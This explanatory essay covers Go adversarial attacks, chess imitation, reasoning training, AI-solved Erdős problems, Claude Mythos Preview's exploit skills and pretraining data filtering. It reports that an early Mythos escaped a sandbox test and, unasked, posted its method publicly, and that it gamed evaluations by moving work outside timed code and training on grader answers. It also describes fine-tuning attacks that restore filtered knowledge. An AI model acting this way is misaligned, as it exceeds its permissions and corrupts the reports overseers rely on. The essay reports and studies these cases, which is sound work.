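### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This *adversary* won by setting a trap, although it played Go so poorly that human amateurs could easily beat it.

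In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, then gradually surrounded it. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary could win even when KataGo explored up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert but not a professional, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

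KataGo probably misjudges ring-shaped groups because they hardly ever came up when it played itself. Perfect play would leave opponents nothing to exploit, but self-play corrects only the mistakes that lead to worse results in the program's own games. KataGo's designers wanted a program that could beat everyone, but training it against itself left this weakness in place.

KataGo's developer then added positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more attack positions in February 2024, but another adversary, which aimed for a bigger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary used a different trick to make KataGo give it two stones. Replacing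 the network's architecture did not remove the weakness either.

After the repairs, the adversaries won less often than they had against the undefended KataGo, and they had to find more complicated traps. But 56% is still a remarkably high win rate for a weak player against a superhuman one. A rating measures average performance against ordinary opponents, so it poorly predicts how a system will do against someone looking for its worst positions.

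### A model that outplayed the players it imitated

Self-play needs a game with exact rules and a clear result. Most human writing has neither, so it matters whether a system can also outperform its teachers by imitating them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that it can, at least at chess.

Researchers trained small transformers to predict the next character in written records of games from the chess site Lichess. The models received no rules, board or player ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The researchers estimated each model's rating by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three difficulty levels.

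The first two models reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score over 90% against them, so the model trained on the weakest players was much better than any of its teachers. The third model was about as strong as the best players it had trained on.

The finished model can outperform its teachers because of how it picks a move. Suppose that in some position every player plays the right move 40% of the time and each of three wrong moves 20% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the four moves those same probabilities. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it is right 40% of the time, like its teachers. But the user can make the most probable move more likely by lowering a setting called *temperature*. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

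| Temperature | Chance of the right move | Chance of each wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| 0.2 | 91.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

At a sampling temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the players' most common move, which in this position is the right one. This works like a vote in which the good move wins because the players agree on it more often than on any particular mistake.

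A model trained on players with different strengths can also outperform all of them. Suppose one player always finds the right move in openings and guesses among four moves in endings, while another does the opposite. If half of all positions are openings and the rest are endings, each player is right 62.5% of the time. A model that imitates both equally is also right 62.5% of the time, because in every position one player knows the right move and the other has a one-in-four chance of guessing it. At a low temperature, the model picks the move it rates most probable, which is the right one in every position.

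Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting, exact imitation at a temperature of 1 can never beat the best teacher, because an average can't exceed its highest member. Taking the vote can fail as well:

- If players share a mistake, the vote makes it worse. When 45% fall for the same trap and 40% find the right move, the model falls for the trap every time, and is worse than its teachers.
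- If the players are already consistent, there is little noise to remove. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model did not improve, and they found less variety in the moves of its training set.
- If hardly anyone finds the right move, it never wins the vote.

Real positions differ greatly from the simplified example. The weakest-trained model chose Stockfish's top move only 29.6% of the time at a temperature near zero, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, with much bigger gains in a few positions. This suggests that it improved mostly by avoiding blunders.

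The researchers also tested several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lowering the temperature improved their scores. This supports the mechanism, but it compares the models only with themselves, so it doesn't show that any of them outdid the people whose writing they had learned from. The mechanism works like a vote, which can only select an answer that someone has proposed. Zhang and colleagues say their result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

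### Training on answers that a computer can check

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned in a way closer to AlphaZero's. The model practised on mathematics and programming problems through reinforcement learning, and a program checked each final answer or ran the code against tests. The designers also rewarded the model for setting out its reasoning before its answer.

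The training compares several attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Gradient descent makes the words of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing about solving it.

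During training, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its own earlier steps, although nobody had programmed it to. Its reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, because the reward did not depend on readability or on keeping to one language. DeepSeek added example solutions and further training to make its public model, R1.

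The "Zero" in R1-Zero's name is a little misleading. AlphaZero started from random weights, while R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics written by people. So researchers disagree about whether the reward training taught it to reason or only brought out abilities it had acquired in pretraining.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts, often a few hundred, the original models overtook them.

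| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more reliable on A but eliminated its rare successes on B. On this reading, reward training works like a low temperature, except that a checker selects the answers instead of a vote. Another 2025 result, from Rulin Shao and colleagues, points the same way. They found that one family of models, Qwen, got much better at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the ability must have been there already. But random rewards did little for other families of models, so Qwen is a risky basis for general conclusions.

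Counting any success in hundreds of attempts also overstates the original models' ability. Answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 256 times has a 23% chance of guessing the right one at least once. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia also reported in 2025 that a small model trained for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had.

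Part of this dispute is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the original model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the solution 60% of the time. It is true both that the model could already do every step and that it can now do something it practically never did before. The example does rule out a fixed limit on what the model can learn. Reward can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, but each improvement lets it sometimes solve harder problems, and reward can then strengthen those successes. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in this way.

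### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem is a good test of whether a system has surpassed its teachers, because there is no solution for it to copy, but someone has to check that the problem really is unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks those problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post.

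The claims made in 2026 are much stronger. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said it was discovered using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 1 August, OpenAI published results on ten more problems. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 and that people prepared the manuscripts with the same model.

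None of the ten had been peer-reviewed when SiliconANGLE reported on them the next day, though Bloom called them "big news". Announcements like these also leave out the failures, which Adamczewski and Bloom tried to include in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site, choosing ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI, Adamczewski's research institute, gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help.

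The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A separate program then confirmed that each proof established exactly the right statement and assumed nothing extra. With these checks, a false proof is very unlikely to pass. But requiring Lean can hide some ability, because a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. More attempts and bigger budgets raised Astra's total to five. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, including 172 failed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures.

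One of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, are one example, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller largest member. Erdős asked how small the largest member can be. For a set of n numbers, powers of two make it 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and the best construction before 2026 made it about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the multiplier could not go below some fixed positive number. Astra's proof shows that it can get as close to zero as anyone likes if the set is large enough.

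A vote among mathematicians would not have produced this disproof, since no one had disproved the conjecture in 95 years. But the proof doesn't necessarily contain an idea unlike any that people have had. It uses linear algebra, and Bloom found it more natural to restate it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed. They say that people have not yet properly digested the proofs.

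Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions from outside Epoch, with or without AI, and many came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. It therefore shows how fast the problems are being solved, but it is a poor measure of how often a model succeeds when it tries. Astra's two out of 68 is still the controlled result for that.

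Epoch tested a finished model, so its results can't settle whether the model's ability came from pretraining or reward training. They show that an exact checker is useful beyond games. Lean can reject a bad proof as reliably as the rules of chess identify a checkmate, and a designer can use Lean without knowing how to find a proof.

No such checker exists for judging whether a question is good. People posed all 68 conjectures, and Bloom judged which were worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that finding the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result used to prove a theorem) is often much harder than proving it.

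## Claude Mythos Preview: a skill its makers say they did not train for

Language models have improved quickly at programming partly because computers can check much software almost as exactly as Lean checks proofs. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at attacking software that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic attributed this skill to the model's general abilities, not to training in attacking software.

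In security research, a *vulnerability* is a fault that lets someone do what the software's makers meant to prevent, and an *exploit* is a working method of taking advantage of one. Suppose an online shop calculates bills by multiplying price by quantity, and its program accepts negative quantities. A customer who orders −3 shirts at $20 each gets a bill of −$60, which the shop may pay out as a refund. The missing check for negative quantities is the vulnerability, and the order for −3 shirts is the exploit.

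### The announcement and the restricted release

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Outsiders could not check most of these findings at the time, because Anthropic kept the details secret until the software's makers had fixed the faults. According to a passage by Anthropic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*, human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. So the figure of "thousands" rested mostly on the model's own ratings.

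Anthropic gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies, along with more than 40 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair faults before attackers had a similar tool. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. In October 2026 it expanded access to its models' cybersecurity skills, and security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers.

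Anthropic attributes the model's skill at this work to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". "Agentic" here means carrying out a long task without step-by-step direction. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company adds that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find its faults. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability and raises governance questions* gives the best-known version of the claim, which is that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these capabilities and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

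### What other organisations measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI later tested a stronger version, which finished in six of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to measure either success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three to six could be luck.

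The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had no staff defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In its first tests, the model failed to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment.

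Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for and against Anthropic's claims.

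Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, into one score for each model. By that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The two models had looked alike partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored close to the maximum on the older tests. The version Anthropic gave its partners completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed.

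The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* vulnerabilities is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. The program's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding them than those tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which vulnerabilities matter.

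Anthropic's tests show the same difference between finding faults and using them. The company gave its models crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and asked them to build exploits, with several of the browser's protections removed. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 4.6 succeeded less than 1% of the time and Mythos Preview 72.4% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two faults, so the comparison exaggerates the range of its skill. When the testers removed those two faults, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both tests it used four different faults, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

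### What "not explicitly trained" leaves out

People soon repeated Anthropic's claim in stronger forms. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the danger to general improvements rather than any specialised cyber training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, saying that Anthropic "didn't train" the model on security-related tasks. The claim about PaLM and Bengali grew similarly, from a statement about what Google set out to teach into one about what the training data contained.

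Anthropic has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check the stronger version of the claim. The *System Card* describes the data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The private datasets could contain almost anything, and the public internet includes security textbooks, reports on thousands of old vulnerabilities, and solutions to hacking competitions. Anthropic filters its data, but unless it removed all of this material, the pretraining data included many worked examples of the skill.

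Even without such examples, training a model to program would teach it much of what it needs to find vulnerabilities. A programmer repairing the shop's billing program and a thief exploiting it both have to notice what happens when the quantity is negative. If developers reward a model for code that passes tests, and some of the tests use odd inputs such as −3, training favours weights that help the model work out what a program will do with such inputs.

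Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits, which is a long programming task even though it seems further from ordinary programming. The model has to write code, run it, work out why it failed and try again, perhaps dozens of times, and it can check whether the exploit works. Developers train models on long tasks like this because customers want models that can finish whole software projects.

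If Anthropic's account is accurate, nobody gave the model an objective of attacking software, so it went beyond its instructions in a limited way. PaLM's ability to translate is a close comparison, and researchers studied it by training smaller models without the translated sentences in its data. Training smaller models without security texts would similarly show how much of Mythos Preview's skill comes from those texts and how much from programming in general. Until someone does this, Anthropic's explanation that the skill "emerged from general improvements" is plausible but untested, and only Anthropic knows what was in the data.

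### What Anthropic wanted

Anthropic wanted a model that could understand and repair complex software, and Mythos Preview can. The model also gained the ability to attack software, a side effect that Anthropic did not want available to everyone, so the company gave up general sales of its most capable model. But Mythos Preview was not disobeying when it attacked The Last Ones or built a Firefox exploit, because people had asked it to do those things.

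Some of the model's behaviour did go against what people wanted. Digital Watch describes a test in which researchers put an early version in an isolated computing environment and told it to try to escape and contact one of them. It escaped and sent him an email, as instructed. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, though nobody had asked it to.

The *System Card* also describes less dramatic examples. In one test, the model had to make a training program run faster, and it moved nearly all the work into a part of the program that was not timed. In another, it had to forecast future values in a series. It found the answers the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic's staff had not seen either trick in these tests before, and they excluded the affected scores.

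These cases provide better evidence than the hacking skill does that a system can depart from its designers' intentions, but the skill makes such departures more serious. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far by almost every measure, but warned that the model's rare misbehaviour could be very concerning because it was so capable.

### What Anthropic already knew

Anthropic's staff had been measuring this skill for some time. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the company had helped to develop the year before. Models try to steal simulated money from *smart contracts*, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The total that models could steal had been doubling every 1.1 months. The researchers expected this growth to slow down eventually, but for models released from Opus 4.5 onwards the total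 doubled every 0.7 months. A total in dollars is an erratic measure, since one contract that holds a lot of money can change it greatly, but the skill was clearly improving.

Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had also found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere the company looked. The model could seldom turn them into working exploits. Early in Mythos Preview's training, signs of strong general ability worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use the model widely.

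The company had no measure of how close its models were to building exploits reliably. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the existing public tests of exploit-building were too easy to show what Mythos Preview could do. People outside the company had even less warning, or had not believed it. Mowshowitz writes that many senior US officials had insisted such a model would never appear.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

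Whether better measurements would have helped depends on a dispute about language models in general. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did well. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on short sums such as adding three-digit numbers, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

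*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argues that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a four-digit number and gets each digit right half the time. It gets the whole number right only 6% of the time (0.5⁴), but that rises to 66% if it improves to 90% on each digit. Counting only perfect answers can therefore make steady progress on individual digits look like a sudden leap.

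"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, and most of the sudden jump in performance between smaller and larger models became a gradual improvement. It also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave no credit for a near miss. With a strict enough score, it produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any.

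Their argument explains why the graph jumps, but the jump can still matter. A customer has no use for a sum with three correct digits out of four. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones has not taken over the network. But a defender who knows only how often models complete all 32 may think there is nothing to worry about.

### A chain of 32 steps

If a model has the same probability p of completing each of the 32 steps in AISI's network, and the run ends when it fails one, its chance of completing all 32 is p³². The average number of steps it completes is p + p² + … + p³².

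| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19.4% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 37.7% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72.5% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% still fails almost every run, but a further, slightly smaller rise to 99% lets it complete nearly three-quarters of them. People who recorded only completed runs would see little progress and then a large jump.

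This simple model fits AISI's results fairly well. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which corresponds to a 95.3% chance of success at each step and a 21% chance of completing a run. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which corresponds to 97.6% per step and a 46% chance of completing a run. Opus 4.6 actually completed none of its ten runs and Mythos Preview completed three of ten, both a little below the prediction but within the range of chance. In this model, an increase of 2.3 percentage points in reliability per step accounts for the apparent difference between failure and success.

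Real steps are not equally hard, though, and a single step that a model can't do will stop every run, however reliable the model is on the others. In Cooling Tower, the early Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial equipment, so its score is little evidence of how it would have handled that equipment.

A newer test, ExploitBench, suggests that such obstacles exist. It covers 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and it gives credit for up to 16 steps towards a complete exploit. Cheng and colleagues report that all the models they tested could trigger the vulnerabilities, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards got any further. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the next major barrier, and it reached the top level on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model reached that level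 on any of them with the same setup.

Even with partial credit for near misses, large gaps remained between models at particular stages. Scores that ignore near misses therefore explain only part of Mythos Preview's leap, and some stages were probably beyond the older models in practice.

### Predicting the next jump

Researchers have had some success at forecasting abilities before they appear. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It used the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes smoothly and registers an improvement from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000. OpenAI said that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

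Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks, models stay at chance level until their general error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when performance is scored on a continuous scale. That year, Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a given task, which made the jump in performance appear at a smaller size, and used this to predict when ordinary models would make the same jump. At best, they could predict it for models trained with four times as much computing power. This is useful but limited, because a developer may increase computing power by more than that from one model to the next.

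All these methods need someone to choose the task beforehand. The researchers who studied modular addition had a similar problem, because they didn't know what to measure until they had the finished network. Anthropic had at least chosen the right subject, and a test that gave partial credit for exploits might have shown how close Opus 4.6 came to succeeding.

A measure of general ability would have helped less. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many kinds of test, and the best models' score on it has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. On Anthropic's version of the index, however, improvement sped up with Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated the recent rate at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where it divided the two periods, but warned that it had few tests hard enough to measure the model's ability precisely.

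People disagree about what that bend means. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports the writer Ramez Naam's view that Anthropic had only moved from trailing OpenAI to narrowly leading it, so the field as a whole had not sped up. Mowshowitz thinks the right comparison is between successive Claude models, and that this shows a break in the trend. He attributes the break mostly to size, because Anthropic had worked out how to train a larger model usefully. Anthropic credits advances by its human researchers but keeps the details secret.

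The arithmetic of long chains can explain why steady progress looks sudden, but not why it was fast. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes Opus 4.6 as already a notable jump in February, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months later. In the simple model, the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate roughly doubles whenever its failure rate per step halves. Three halvings raise its success rate per step from 90% to 98.75%, and its chance of completing 32 steps from 3% to 67%. The three halvings would take two years at eight months each, or one year at four months each.

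A defender who assumed the slower rate when the faster one was true would expect twice as much time to prepare as they really had. Scoring the tests less strictly would not by itself correct that mistake, because it is about how fast the models improve.

Anthropic's staff foresaw that the skill would grow, but they could not tell from their tests how soon it would become dangerous. Epoch estimates that, on the earlier trend, a model this good at building exploits would have arrived in about November 2026 instead of April, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. Misjudging the timing of a skill by several months while already measuring it is a smaller failure of foresight than missing an ability nobody had thought to test, but it still left software makers less time to repair their programs.

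## Limiting a model by leaving things out of its training data

Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, but the model could still attack software. Designers can instead try to keep a model from acquiring an ability by removing text about it before pretraining, which researchers call *data filtering*. But GPT-2 still learned some French from the small amount of French text that OpenAI's filter had missed.

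Filtering matters most for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it, and the developer can't monitor how people use it or take the copies back.

### A filter for dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biology that might help someone make a biological weapon out of the training data. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, trained several transformers from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, and only the choice of text differed.

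The filter had two stages:

1. A language model read about 15,000 papers on the subject and picked out technical terms that seldom occur in general text. This produced a list of 6,178 terms. Software then searched every document in the training data and kept those with fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92% of them.
2. A small network, trained on examples of dangerous biology, ordinary biology and other text, scored the remaining documents. The software removed those that scored above a threshold.

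The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final part, which used more specialised text. Another version filtered the main part the same way but used both stages in the final part, where it removed 5.0%. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model was trained on the same amount. Every version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

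In tests, the word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only about half of the documents it flagged were on the subject. A strict filter therefore throws away a lot of harmless science.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about background knowledge that is harmless in itself. Someone could get 46% of the questions right without knowing the subject, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they never gave the model the four options together, and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

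| Test | No filter | Word list only | Word list, with the second stage in the final part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
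| Everyday situations | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. When each answer was scored separately, the model trained with the strictest filter did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the filters removed only 40% to 50% of the model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice questions, and the researchers suspect this skill also explains an odd result in one of their attacks on the models. The filters barely reduced the models' other abilities.

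These models were weak, though. The researchers stopped increasing the amount of training once the unfiltered model got half of the original questions right, so there was not much knowledge to remove. The tests also covered only facts, and making a weapon takes more than facts.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false biology by adding rewritten papers full of errors to the final part of its training. They expected this to work better than leaving the subject out, but adding the false papers often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions. They suspect the papers still made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

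### Retraining, and answers supplied in the prompt

An attacker with the weights can try to restore the missing knowledge. The researchers simulated this by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

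One of those methods is *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous subjects and leave it unchanged on others. Before any attack, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the dangerous subject. A company adapting the model for its own use could therefore remove the protection by accident. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

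An attack of 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The public dataset and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and text about real weapons might be harder still to assemble. But they don't know how good an attacker's text would have to be.

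Filtering was much less effective when the prompt contained the answer. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they could find the answers in it without having learned the subject. Circuit breaking prevented this, and the two methods together resisted more kinds of attack than either alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

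This weakness matters because many systems can now search the web. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise warns that search tools can give a model the information its designers kept out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is less reassuring if the information is too technical for the attacker to understand.

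### Removing words instead of documents

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on questions about these subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure the model's advantage over guessing, which fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The success was modest, but the model's scores on other subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly.

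The experiment also showed that a filter can look better than it is. The most accurate of six ways to identify harmful text used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the training data, so Chen and colleagues used it only to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. Models trained after this extra check did slightly *better* on the dangerous questions than models with no filter. The researchers had measured accuracy on documents written by a language model, and they think real web pages were probably too different.

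Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A page about gardening may have one sentence about an infection, and a document filter has to keep or delete the whole page. The paper cites the French phrases in GPT-2's English training pages as a reason to look inside documents.

Rathi and Radford did not have the computing power to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. During training, they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them.

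Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. That unfiltered model would have about 21 million weights, since the computing needed for efficient training grows roughly with the square of a model's size. Removing whole documents instead only matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. When asked about red eyes, one gave the cause as "a combination of factors such as a red eye". Its knowledge of biology fell slightly, but its scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably.

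The encouraging trend with size may not continue. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable one might learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses. Their classifier's labels differed from the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but the model then also gets worse at everything else.

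### Facts that nobody wrote down

Even a perfect filter might fail if a model could work out the missing fact from other text. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about a place called "City 50337". Each statement gave the place's distance or direction from another city, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. None named the hidden city, Paris.

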